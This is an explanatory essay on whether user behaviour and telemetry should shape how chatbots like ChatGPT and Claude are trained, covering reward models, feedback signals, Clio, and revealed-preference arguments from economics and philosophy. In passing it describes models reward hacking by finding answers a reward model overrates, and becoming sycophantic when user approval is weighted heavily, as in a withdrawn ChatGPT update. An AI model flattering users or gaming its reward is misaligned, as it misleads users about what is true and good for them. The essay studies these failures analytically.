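# Should User Workarounds and Usage Data Steer What AI Models Are Trained to Do?

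## How a user's actions enter a model's training

ChatGPT (from OpenAI), Claude (from Anthropic) and similar chatbots are large language models, programs that write text piece by piece by predicting what should come next. The companies that run them record how people use them. This record, called usage telemetry, includes the prompts people type, the answers they rate, the requests they retry, the text they edit, the length of their sessions and their return visits. The record is very large. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that more than 1 billion people use ChatGPT. Some of the record shows workarounds, which are things users do to get a result that the model does not give when asked plainly. For example, a user might reword a request that the model refused, or feed it a long report one chapter at a time because it handled the whole report badly.

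People disagree about how far this record should determine what models learn to do. Users' behaviour can be better evidence of what they need than a developer's guess, but it can also reflect what pleased them for a moment. "Learning from users" covers several different arrangements, and an argument that works for one can fail for another, so this section first explains how they work.

### Post-training and reward

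Developers build a model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of writing. The resulting model can continue almost any document, but it doesn't reliably answer questions. It may follow a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. In post-training, developers train the model to behave as they want.

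OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two stages of training. (Sycophancy is telling users what pleases them at the expense of what is true or good for them.) The model first learns to imitate ideal answers written by people or existing models. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, the company's software scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Such a score is called a reward signal. ChatGPT's training combines several reward signals, and somebody has to choose how much weight each one gets. They cover whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it fits OpenAI's model specification, the company's written account of how its models should behave.

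A program can produce some of these numbers easily, for example by checking a sum. It cannot check a letter of condolence in the same way, and people cannot read everything a model writes during training. Developers therefore train a reward model, a second model that predicts a rating or reaction and supplies the number automatically.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the version of this recipe that produced OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They showed paid labellers between four and nine answers to the same prompt and asked for a ranking. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. The reward model gives every answer a score, and its training adjusts the scores until the gap between two answers matches the odds that a labeller prefers one to the other:

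probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and an answer that scores one point higher than another has about a 73% chance of being preferred. The main model is then trained to produce answers that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started, because the reward model is only an approximation. With enough training toward high scores, the main model will find answers that the reward model overrates. This is one form of reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing what the designers wanted the reward to measure.

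A reward model learns to predict whatever reaction its examples contain, so the same procedure works with thumbs-up clicks in place of paid labellers' rankings. Its score then predicts clicks.

### Explicit and implicit feedback

Explicit feedback is a judgement the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-up, a choice between two answers shown side by side, or a heart reaction, which Meta has tried as a reward. These signals make the user's preference clear but usually come without an explanation. Implicit feedback is a judgement the company infers from what the user does next, such as rephrasing the request, leaving, or keeping an edit.

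Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations from two public collections. Later in the conversations, more than half of these messages contained feedback on the previous answer. Praise was rare. The complaints fell into four types: the user rephrases the request, says the answer is wrong, says it is wrong and explains how to fix it, or asks for something it left out. Rephrasing is also probably the most common workaround, and the log records it even if the user never presses a feedback button.

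Interpreting the trace is harder. A user who leaves may have found what they needed or given up. A correction may concern the model's answer or the user's own first request. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan. The correction is useful for this user but a bad lesson about pasta recipes in general. In the study, a model sorted complaints from real conversations and classified only 47.9% as ones that should apply to everyone who asks the same question.

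Liu and colleagues and Don-Yehiya and colleagues disagree about how useful complaints are for training. Liu and colleagues used complaints to write better answers and trained a model on them. The model improved on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues blame such results in large part on how answers are graded. In real conversations, a large model fixed the problem 89% of the time when it saw the user's complaint and 70% when it didn't. For a small model, the figures were 53% and 26%. But when only the reply written with the complaint fixed the problem, an AI judge preferred that reply just 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. The figures from real conversations are uncertain because the automatic check used to produce them agreed only weakly with a human reader. However, the team found the same pattern in tests on deliberately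 damaged answers, where the check agreed well with the reader. Complaints do seem to carry information, but turning it into a dependable reward is a separate problem.

### Four routes into the model

The simplest way to bring users' actions into training is to train the model on their prompts, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT. At first, people did not often send plain instructions to the older GPT-3, so OpenAI's contractors, about 40 of them, wrote prompts. They based some on the uses that applicants had described when they joined the waiting list. Once an early InstructGPT was running on the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's API models, OpenAI began using customers' prompts. It used about 13,000 prompts for demonstrations and 33,000 for rankings, from both customers and contractors, and 31,000 for reinforcement learning, all from customers. It took at most 200 prompts from any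 one user, removed personal information, and excluded prompts from finished products built on its models. OpenAI repeatedly notified Playground users that it might train on what they typed.

Customers' prompts changed the tasks the model was trained on. Academic datasets of the time leaned towards classification and question answering because those are easy to mark. Those tasks made up about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. On customers' prompts, labellers preferred InstructGPT to two models, each trained on a large academic collection, 78% and 79% of the time. This comparison favours InstructGPT because the test prompts came from the same source as its training prompts. Even a version of InstructGPT trained without reinforcement learning did better than the academic models, so reinforcement learning cannot fully explain the result.

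When developers train a model on users' prompts, the prompts determine which tasks it practises, but human labellers make almost all the judgements about quality, following the developer's instructions. Ouyang and colleagues concede that a labeller who sees only the prompt can misunderstand what the user wanted.

On the reward route, the user's reaction serves as the reward, or a reward model learns to predict it. No one reviews individual replies. People only choose beforehand which reaction to count, and that choice strongly affects what the model learns. Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026), in *What you reward is what you learn*, let a service robot in a public place adjust how fast and how fully it spoke over 12 days and more than 1,400 encounters. They compared three rewards: a good rating from the passer-by, a properly closed conversation, and a conversation of at least two turns. Each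 led the robot to favour a different mix of speaking styles. The choice of reward also affected a chatbot's behaviour in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023). Rewarding the chatbot when the user replied at all produced more controversial messages than any other signal tested, possibly because provocation gets replies. A reward that combined the length of the user's reply with signs of joy cut controversial messages from 17% to 8.5%.

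Both of those chatbots learned from a stored log. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) argues for going further and having a deployed model keep updating from its own conversations. Whatever the benefits, this would give people less time to notice that the model was learning the wrong thing from the chosen signal.

In the launch route, users' reactions help a company choose which model to release, but no model is trained on them. In an A/B test, a company gives randomly chosen groups of users different versions of its product and compares their behaviour. OpenAI runs small tests of this kind on candidate models and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The next round of training usually starts from what the company has learned, so over many rounds the process works rather like breeding. GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI put into ChatGPT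 in May 2024, had five major updates in its first year. People formally make the final decision, weighing the test results alongside the company's own evaluations and the impressions of expert testers. How much of a check this provides depends on whether anyone will hold back a model that users appear to like.

### Staff who read the patterns

The staff route relies on human judgement more than the other routes do. Employees study how people use the model, decide what is going well or badly, and write new goals, training data or tests. They cannot read millions of conversations, and many users would object if they tried, so the companies have built tools to summarise the conversations.

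*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system of the same name that Anthropic uses to analyse conversations. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. Software groups similar summaries and discards any group with too few conversations or accounts. A model then gives each remaining group a title and description, and a final check removes descriptions that still contain private information. Staff see a map of topics and their sizes. In a test on 19,476 invented conversations with known subjects, Clio put 94% in the right broad category, compared with 5% for guessing. For safety investigations, however, Anthropic drops the minimum group sizes and the final check so that a few authorised employees can trace results to accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how private details might also leak from the ordinary summaries.

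The tool can find problems that nobody thought to look for. Tamkin and colleagues grouped conversations that Anthropic's safety filters had flagged and found that whole categories were harmless, such as advice on CVs, programming questions that touched on security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. They treat such findings as leads to check and do not act on them automatically.

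Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights. A staff member now writes a question, Claude answers it for every conversation in the sample, and the staff member sees only categories and percentages. In a report on a trial that opened the tool to outside researchers, Anthropic (2026) admits that a badly worded question sorts conversations into misleading categories, and that the error is hard to catch when nobody can read the originals. Anthropic's own teams revise their questions over weeks.

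The same kind of automatic sorting lies behind the large public studies of what people use chatbots for. OpenAI has a model classify 1 million ChatGPT messages a month. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, went through the data up to September 2026:

| Share of individual users' ChatGPT messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
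| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Work-related, on any topic | 51.6% | 32.2% |

*ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) reports that about another fifth of messages seek information. The sample excludes business accounts, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and anyone who has opted out of training, and *Signals individual data* (OpenAI, 2026) warns that it probably understates business and technical use. Some of the fall in programming may be due to programmers moving to Codex. Claude's users seem to differ from ChatGPT's. Anthropic's June 2026 report on the economic effects of AI found that explanations were the main product of 17% of conversations, documents and reports of 15%, guidance of 11%, and code and technical work of about a sixth. Personal use rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just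 under 50% at weekends.

Staff can use counts like these to see what is common, but they need a standard to judge what is going wrong. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) is the best worked example so far. Staff sampled 1 million conversations and found that about 6% asked for personal guidance. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of those conversations and in 25% of the ones about relationships. Sycophancy was also more common where users pushed back against Claude's view (18%) than where they did not (9%), and people discussing relationships pushed back most. The team then wrote artificial scenarios that copied these patterns of pushback, had Claude answer them, and had a second copy of Claude grade the answers against the company's written principles. They tested new models on real conversations in which older ones had flattered the user. On relationship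 guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor. Anthropic does not claim that the new data caused the improvement, since much else changes between models.

When a user objects to an answer, a reward based on user reactions counts the objection against the answer, so training nudges the model towards giving way. Anthropic's staff looked at the same sort of objection and drew the opposite lesson, concluding that Claude should have held its ground more often.

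### How much weight

Even with the signals and the route fixed, the weights can reverse the outcome. Suppose a user pastes in the opening chapter of a novel and asks whether it is ready to send to agents. It isn't. A frank reply explains why, and scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, meaning how favourably users react to an answer when they receive it. A flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. Give approval a weight of w and quality the remaining 1 − w:

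frank reply: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering reply: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The flattering reply scores higher once w exceeds 1/3. At w = 0.2 the frank reply leads by 0.74 to 0.66, and at w = 0.5 it trails by 0.65 to 0.75. The quality scores are the same in both cases, and quality may still carry the larger weight when the flattering reply overtakes the frank one.

A developer can make the flattering reply win without lowering the weight on quality. If that weight stays at 1 and approval is added, the flattering reply wins once approval's weight exceeds 0.5. Only the ratio between the weights matters, so adding one signal weakens the others. Small additions also accumulate. With quality weighted at 0.7 and approval at 0.3, the frank reply is just ahead, 0.71 to 0.69. Suppose the developer then adds a signal for whether the user comes back the next day, with a weight of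 0.2, and the frank reply scores 0.5 on it while the flattering one scores 0.7. The flattering reply now leads, 0.83 to 0.81, although neither user signal would have been enough alone. Real training shifts the probabilities of replies instead of picking a winner, but it pushes in the same direction. OpenAI gave much the same explanation, a weakened main signal, for the April 2025 ChatGPT update that it withdrew for sycophancy.

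One route can also undo a limit set on another. A developer might cautiously give user approval a weight of only 0.2 in training, then choose between candidate models by comparing their thumbs-up rates. Approval has a weight of 1 in that choice, so the more flattering candidate wins.

Whether user behaviour should steer training is therefore too broad a question for a yes or no answer. The answer depends on which signals enter training, by which route, and with how much weight.

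## The argument from revealed preference

The main argument for letting usage steer training comes from economics. Revealed preference is the idea that what people choose shows what they prefer. If a shopper keeps buying rye bread when white bread costs the same, nobody needs to ask her which she likes better. Applied to chatbots, the argument has five premises:

1. What people choose shows what they prefer, especially when the choice costs them something.
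2. Usage telemetry captures choices of this kind.
3. Users' preferences exist independently of the model, so using it does not create or change them.
4. Developers can add up these preferences fairly across users.
5. Developers should train a model to satisfy its users' preferences.

If all five are true, usage should steer training.

Premises 2 and 3 are empirical. Researchers can check whether a thumbs-up or a long session reflects a real choice, and whether a chatbot changes what its users want. Premise 4 combines a factual claim about whose behaviour the record contains with a judgement about fairness. The truth of premise 1 depends heavily on what "prefer" means, although it looks like a factual claim. Premise 5 is a moral claim, which usage data cannot establish. The meaning of "prefer" that makes premise 1 easiest to defend also makes premise 5 hard to believe.

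### The case for trusting users

The people who judge a model's answers are often strangers to the conversation. Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025), who ran the experiment that used heart reactions as a reward, object in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that paid annotators apply guidelines written by researchers, so the model learns the researchers' idea of a good answer. An annotator can tell whether a letter to a landlord is polite and well organised, but may not know that the tenant's last polite letter got no reply. The tenant may never tell the chatbot this, but it affects which draft she sends.

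Developers' own taste is a poor substitute for usage data. A company's staff know their own kind of work best, and may not think to test a model on sermons or letters to a benefits office. The academic datasets of InstructGPT's day also missed many of the things people used models for.

Overruling users also looks paternalistic. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen has argued that choices do not always reveal a person's interests, because people in oppressive circumstances may lower their expectations and accept their situation. The Institute of Economic Affairs' *Amartya Sen as Paternalist* contrasts this with the traditional liberal view that people's choices are a reasonable guide to what they value. Similarly, once a chatbot company decides that its users' choices do not reflect their real interests, users have no way to show the company that it is wrong, because it will see even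 someone who deletes the warnings from every answer as someone who needs them.

The argument is most convincing when people put effort into getting what they choose. Someone who spends an evening pasting a 300-page report into a chatbot chapter by chapter and joining the summaries by hand shows that she wants a summary of the whole report. A heart reaction is weaker evidence because it takes only one tap. Repeated choices are also more convincing. The economist Charles Plott argued in 1996 that people discover their preferences through practice, so experienced choosers with something at stake should make fewer of the mistakes that psychologists find in the laboratory. A programmer who has rejected the same kind of code suggestion two hundred times probably dislikes it.

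### What a choice can show

Economists once explained people's purchases by utility, a quantity of satisfaction that nobody could observe. In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson complained that even the most modern work kept traces of this idea, and he proposed to base the theory of demand on choices alone. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, he aimed to tell from a shopper's purchases whether a change in prices had left her better off.

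Suppose coffee costs £2 and tea £1, and a shopper spends £8 on three coffees and two teas. Coffee then falls to £1 and tea rises to £2, and she spends £8 on six coffees and one tea. She could have bought her old basket for £7 but chose not to, so she seems to prefer the new one and to be better off after the price change.

This reasoning works only if her choices are consistent. Economists call this condition the weak axiom of revealed preference, which requires that someone who chooses X when Y is available never chooses Y when X is also available. The shopper meets this condition because her new basket would have cost £13 at the old prices, more than she could afford, so she never rejected it.

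Inferring preferences from choices also requires knowing what alternatives the person had, and usage data rarely records them. A user who keeps a mediocre cover letter may have preferred it to writing her own, asking the model to try again, or using a rival chatbot. She did not reject the better letter the model might have written, because she never saw it.

Sensible people often violate the weak axiom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of a polite dinner guest who declines an apple when it is the last piece of fruit in the basket, but takes an apple when there is also an orange. In another example, a visitor chooses tea at a friend's house over going home, but goes home when the friend offers tea or cocaine, because the extra option changes what the visitor thinks of the evening. A student might react similarly to a tutoring chatbot, working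 happily through its hints until it offers to write the whole essay, and then closing the window. The usage data would show her abandoning hints that she had been choosing all week.

Defenders of revealed preference reply that the options should be described more finely. Taking the last apple and taking one of several pieces of fruit are different acts, they argue, so the guest never contradicted herself. Hédoin, in *Sen's criticism of revealed preference theory and its 'neo-samuelsonian critique'*, examines a modern school of economists who regard Sen's objections as innocuous. The reply does rescue consistency, but an economist with enough freedom to redescribe the options can make any behaviour consistent. To choose the right description, the economist also has to know why the guest refused the apple, which is the sort of fact that revealed preference was supposed to make unnecessary.

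A quicker way to make premise 1 safe is to define preference as choice. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that in older theory, economists started from a preference, such as a wish for pleasure, and used it to explain the choice. In revealed preference theory, they start from the choice, and the preference is only a formal summary of it. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, quoted in Hausman (2012), treat "utility maximization" and "choice" as synonyms. On this reading, a user who clicks on flattery prefers flattery, because preferring it just means clicking on it.

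But premise 5 then implies that developers should produce more of whatever people click on, and it is hard to see why they should. The shopper's choices mattered because they were evidence of how well off she was, whereas a summary of clicks doesn't matter in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that even among philosophers who base well-being on preferences, few think that satisfying just any preference makes a person better off.

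If preferences are instead states of mind, premise 5 becomes attractive again, but premise 1 can now be false. Hausman, among other philosophers, stresses that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Suppose a man thanks a chatbot for its tax advice, files his return, and gets a fine because the advice was wrong. He preferred correct advice and thought he had it. Training the model to give correct advice, even if users like it less, is hardly paternalism, because it serves the aim he already had. The charge of paternalism is much more serious when a company overrides an informed choice about the user's own life.

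The economist Murray Rothbard holds one of the strongest versions of premise 1. In *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*, he argues that people's actions always express their desires, and that an observer can discover specific desires only from real actions. But he rejects Samuelson's assumption that a person's preferences stay the same from one choice to the next. An action shows what someone preferred at that moment. Developers who train a model on this spring's clicks and release it in the autumn to answer different questions have to assume, against Rothbard, that preferences stay the same.

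### Preferences people would stand by

Sen (1973), in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, makes a different argument against the link between choice and preference, using the prisoner's dilemma. Two suspects are held in separate cells. Each gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both get shorter sentences if neither confesses than if both do. Suppose both stay silent out of loyalty. Someone who inferred their preferences from their choices would conclude that each prefers the outcome of silence to that of confessing. In fact, each would welcome the shorter sentence that confessing would bring, but is following a rule of loyalty.

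*Rational Fools* (Sen 1977) uses "commitment" to mean acting on a principle even when doing so leaves one worse off. Economists had used a single ranking of options to represent a person's interests, her welfare, her view of what she ought to do, and her actual choices. Sen questioned whether one ranking could do all this, and wrote that a person with no use for the distinctions "must be a bit of a fool". A teacher who spends three hours on a Sunday evening with a chatbot, writing a separate comment for each of her thirty pupils when she would rather be finished, is acting from commitment. If a company treats those hours as a sign of what she enjoys, and trains the model to produce more evenings like it, she is worse off.

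The premises use "prefer" for different entries on Sen's list. Premise 1 is about actual choices, while premise 5 needs something like welfare.

John Harsanyi, a Hungarian-American economist who based his ethics on preferences, tried to close the gap. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), he separated manifest preferences from true ones. A person's manifest preferences are those her behaviour shows, including any that rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. Her true preferences are those she would have if she knew the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and was in a fit state to choose. Harsanyi thought only true preferences should count in morality. True preferences are close to considered preferences, meaning what a person would want after reflection and with the relevant facts.

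More facts would not help everyone, though. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt describes an addict who wants not to act on his craving for a drug but takes it anyway. Another addict takes the drug too, but is content with his craving. Someone who watched only what they did could not tell them apart. Frankfurt argues that people have wants about their own wants, and care which wants they act on.

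Chatbot users sometimes leave evidence of both levels of preference. A novelist might write in her settings that the chatbot must never flatter her, then give a thumbs-up when it calls her chapter luminous. Both are choices, and the company has a record of both. A developer who trains on the ratings and ignores the settings is choosing which of her conflicting preferences to follow.

A defender of premise 1 can fairly ask why the setting should win. People's reflective wishes may come from guilt, or from what their friends admire. Plenty of readers feel they ought to prefer difficult novels but are happier with thrillers. The philosopher Gary Watson objected to Frankfurt in 1975 that a want about a want is still only a want, and that being higher up does not give it authority. Harsanyi's proposal also has a practical problem. Nobody can observe what a user would want with full information,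 so a company that tries to train a model on true preferences has to guess what they are.

These replies should make a company reluctant to invent wishes for its users, but they are less persuasive when it has little need to guess what users want. The tax advice was wrong under the tax authority's own rules, and the novelist had written down her instruction.

### Two selves, one user

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model this sort of inner conflict mathematically. They begin with a guest at a party who eats nearly all the potato chips in front of him. The host might conclude that he loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest might be hoping that the host will take it away. Their subject is online feeds. They assume that the company behind the feed wants only to make users happy but can see only what users do, so nothing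 that goes wrong in the model comes from greed.

Each user has two selves. "System 1" is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. "System 2" looks ahead, and Kleinberg and colleagues treat its preferences as the user's real ones. An item is a post or a video. For a chatbot, it could be one exchange. Four quantities describe the situation:

- v̄ is the average value of an item to system 2, for as long as system 2 is still interested.
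- W is the value of spending the same time on something else.
- q is the chance, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item hooks system 1, in which case the user goes on to the next item without deciding to. Kleinberg and colleagues call this quality "moreishness".

A session has two phases. In the first, system 2 is getting something out of it. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each one brings a net gain of v̄ − W. Then system 2 has had enough, but the user cannot leave until system 1 lets go. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average. The user gets nothing from them and loses W on each, the value of whatever else she could have been doing. Adding the phases together gives:

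welfare = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the first expression would be negative, system 2 foresees this and the user never opens the app. Both quantities are then zero.

With W = 1, v̄ = 2 and q = 0.75, System 2 wants four items on average and gains 1 from each. The table shows what happens as the company makes its content more moreish. In the third column nothing else changes, while in the last the content also gets better, with a value of 2 + p.

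| p | Session length | Welfare if value stays at 2 | Welfare if value is 2 + p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 0 | 3.2 |

The company can measure only session length. When p rises from 0 to 0.5, sessions grow by a quarter in either case, so the company cannot tell whether it has helped or hurt its users. An A/B test would not settle this, because it would show the same increase.

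If value stays at 2, sessions are longest at p = 0.8, where the user's welfare has fallen to zero. Beyond that point she quits. The company would see use climb steadily and then collapse, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to going cold turkey. If value rises with p, she doesn't quit until p is about 0.88, but her welfare is again zero when sessions are longest.

Usage can rise while welfare falls, even when users never act on impulse. Suppose p is zero and an assistant solves a problem in two exchanges on average, each worth 4 to the user. Her welfare is 6. A wordier assistant takes five exchanges worth 2 each, which makes sessions two and a half times as long and lowers her welfare to 5. She still uses it because 5 is more than the zero she would get without it. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough.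 For a chatbot that people use mainly to get things done, this failure seems at least as likely as the bowl of chips.

Engagement (how many people use a product, how often and for how long) can still be a useful guide. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising it comes close to maximising welfare when no content is very moreish and all items have roughly the same value. They compare such content to salad, which a host can safely keep refilling. Whether a product meets those conditions is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between a coding assistant and a companion chatbot.

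The model may not fully transfer to chatbots. A feed can start the next video automatically, whereas a chatbot normally waits for the user to type, which gives system 2 a chance to stop. In an extension of the model, users must pick the next item from a set of previews. Choosing interrupts system 1, but an attractive preview can set it off again. A chatbot that ends each answer by offering another answer might work the same way. The mathematics cannot show how strong the effect would be.

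A defender of revealed preference can point out that system 2 decides whether to visit. People who keep coming back must expect to gain from it, so a company could measure return visits and ignore session length. This is a good reply, and Kleinberg and colleagues suggest something similar. If sessions grow longer while fewer people visit, the content is probably moreish. But a return visit shows only that the product is better than staying away. At p = 0.8 the user is still just willing to visit, though her welfare could have been 4. The reply also depends on users accurately predicting how their visits will go.

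Critics who would use surveys instead of usage data are replacing one flawed measure with another. According to one view described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people construct their overall preferences when asked for them, so the wording and setting affect their answers. Rothbard rejected questionnaires because the person filling one in is not facing the choice. A founder may say in a survey that she wants tough criticism of her business plan because that is what serious founders say. Surveys also produce far less data than telemetry.

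Kleinberg and colleagues use surveys only to judge how far to trust behaviour. A company can ask a sample of users how satisfied they were with the session they just finished, and compare their answers with the session's length. In their model, if satisfaction rises with length and then falls, the content is valuable but hard to put down. A company could also look for users who, like Frankfurt's reluctant addict, are trying to resist their own desires. If more and more users switch on break reminders while the company is optimising for engagement, that is a sign that engagement is growing at their expense.

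### Should developers aim at preferences at all?

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that even if a company learned what each of its users would want on reflection, satisfying those preferences would be the wrong target. They criticise four views they call preferentist: that people roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, that rational agents maximise expected utility, that an AI system serves a person well by satisfying her preferences, and that it serves many people well by satisfying their preferences added together. The argument from usage doesn't need the claim about rational agents, but it needs something like each of the other three.

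Some of this is already built into the training methods. A standard way to model imperfect choice is to make the probability of choosing an option c proportional to an exponential:

P(c) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of c)

β measures how reliably people choose what is best for them. When it is zero they choose at random, and when it is large they almost always pick the best option. With two options and β set to 1, the model becomes the formula OpenAI used to turn labellers' rankings into scores for InstructGPT. A developer who fits such a formula to users' choices and treats the scores as a measure of what is good for them assumes that users' mistakes are random.

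A large enough sample averages out users' random mistakes but not their systematic ones. If 60% of users pick the more flattering of two answers, the formula gives that answer a lead of about 0.4 points. Those users may be better off with it, or most people may have a weakness for praise that they would later disown. The formula gives the same lead in both cases, and collecting more clicks would only make the estimate of that lead more precise.

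Researchers could try to infer both people's preferences and their biases from the data, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) that shows how hard this is. The same behaviour could come from someone who pursues her preferences sensibly or from someone with the opposite preferences who always does the worst thing for herself. Nobody believes the second explanation, but neither behaviour alone nor a general rule in favour of simpler explanations can rule it out. To learn anything from choices, a researcher has to make assumptions about when people choose well. Defenders can reply, correctly, that everyday knowledge of human beings supplies plenty of these assumptions. But then training depends on someone's view of human nature as well as on usage data, and other people ought to be able to examine that view.

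Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have a second complaint, about treating preferences as basic. People form them from reasons and values, and some values resist being put on a single scale. Preferences also change over time and conflict between settings. A student who signed up in September to learn to write may want, at midnight in November, for the chatbot to write her essay. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) presses the same point: preferences come in layers, from passing wishes to long-term commitments, and it is unclear which layer should have authority. (That paper and *Beyond Preferences* both also hold that people partly construct their preferences as they go, which is trouble for premise 3.)

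A good human tutor would know to help the student plan the essay but refuse to write it, because that is a tutor's role. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that developers train AI systems to meet standards suited to their social roles, such as the role of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake in a role should help negotiate its standards. Under such a standard, an assistant would still have to care a good deal about what the user wants, but its success would not be measured by the user's approval.

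The company will probably write the standards itself, because negotiation among everyone affected is slow and companies update their models often. The parochial taste that premise 5 was meant to escape would then come back as a role description. A chatbot's role is also unclear. The same product is a tutor for one person and a ghostwriter for another, and the best evidence of which role it has is what each person does with it.

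This worry is a reason to give usage data an important role, but it does not make premise 5 true as stated. The tasks people bring to a chatbot are good evidence of the roles it needs to fill, and their workarounds show where it fills them badly. The case for deferring to users is strongest on matters such as tone, length, format and subject, where they can see what they are getting and bear the consequences. It is weakest when they cannot check the answer, as with a patient who can judge whether an explanation of her blood test was clear but usually not whether it was right.

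### People who are not users

Premise 5 also leaves out everyone who is not in the conversation. A fraudster may be happy with a convincing fake invoice, keep it without edits, and come back the next day to ask for ten more. The model has done well by every measure in the telemetry, which has no record of the firm that pays the invoice.

Harsanyi thought some preferences should not count, and excluded those rooted in sadism, envy, resentment and malice. Han and colleagues faced a practical version of this problem at Meta. Their reward model predicted heart reactions, and it sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals because users seldom send a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. Filtering the training data with a safety classifier barely helped. Although the team wanted users' reactions to replace annotators' opinions, it relied on a separate safety reward based on expert annotators'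 judgements.

The natural repair is to narrow the premise, so that developers should satisfy users' preferences unless doing so harms somebody else. Liberals have long limited respect for choice in this way, and the limit would not affect most requests for recipes, spreadsheets and bedtime stories. But it has to come from outside the usage data, which doesn't record the preferences of the people it protects. It also has to cover more than obviously harmful requests. When someone describes a quarrel with her sister and asks who was right, the request is innocent, but the answer she likes best may be the one that takes her side, and her sister will bear the consequences.

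## Workarounds that make up for a missing ability

Some workarounds supply something the model lacks. The user and the developer want the same result, the model falls short of it, and the user does the missing part. A shop owner who has learned that her chatbot adds up badly might tell it to write out every running total, so that she can see where it slips. The company behind the chatbot wants the sum to be right too. That removes most of the trouble with revealed preference, because nobody has to ask whether she would still want correct addition on reflection. (Users who reword a refused request are in a different position, since the developer may have intended the refusal.)

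Her workaround is good evidence because it takes effort and also identifies the defect. Her request for running totals shows that the model loses track in long sums, which a thumbs-down would not show. She has also run a small experiment, in which the plain request failed and the one for running totals succeeded.

Manufacturers have learned from this kind of improvisation for decades. In 1986 the MIT economist Eric von Hippel coined the term "lead users" for people who have a need well before most of the market and who stand to gain a lot from meeting it. They often build their own solution because nobody sells one. In 1988 von Hippel and Glen Urban tested the idea on software for designing circuit boards. Many of the lead users they found had built their own systems, and ordinary users preferred a product concept based on those users' ideas to the products on sale.

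Users are lead users only if other people come to share their need, however much effort they put into meeting it. A man who has spent weeks perfecting a prompt that makes a chatbot talk like a Victorian butler may have a personal taste that few others will ever share.

The effort users put into a workaround doesn't prove that it helps. Many people begin their prompts by telling the model to act like a world-class expert. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert* reports that this habit was tested on six models with graduate-level questions in science, engineering and law. It didn't consistently improve accuracy and sometimes made the answers worse. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all encouraged it in their guidance, so a company that found the phrase in millions of prompts might be measuring how many people follow its own advice.

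Other workarounds once helped, but people keep using them after a new model has made them unnecessary. Staff can check for both problems by running real requests on the current model with and without the workaround. If the results are equally good, there is nothing to fix.

### Getting valid data out of a model

Software developers had a workaround that worked and was still needed. Their programs need data in a fixed layout, often in a format called JSON, which labels each piece of information. A schema lists the labels that must appear and the kind of value that goes with each. A hotel's booking program might require a name, an arrival date and a number of nights. If the model writes "three" where the program expects 3, or puts a friendly sentence before the data, the program may crash.

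According to OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024), developers had long used open-source tools, adjusted their prompts, and resent requests repeatedly to get answers in the format they needed. JSON mode, which OpenAI released in 2023, made valid JSON more likely but did not guarantee that the output would follow a particular schema. The programmer Willison recalls in *OpenAI*, a blog post about the launch of Structured Outputs, that the older modes usually worked but could fail.

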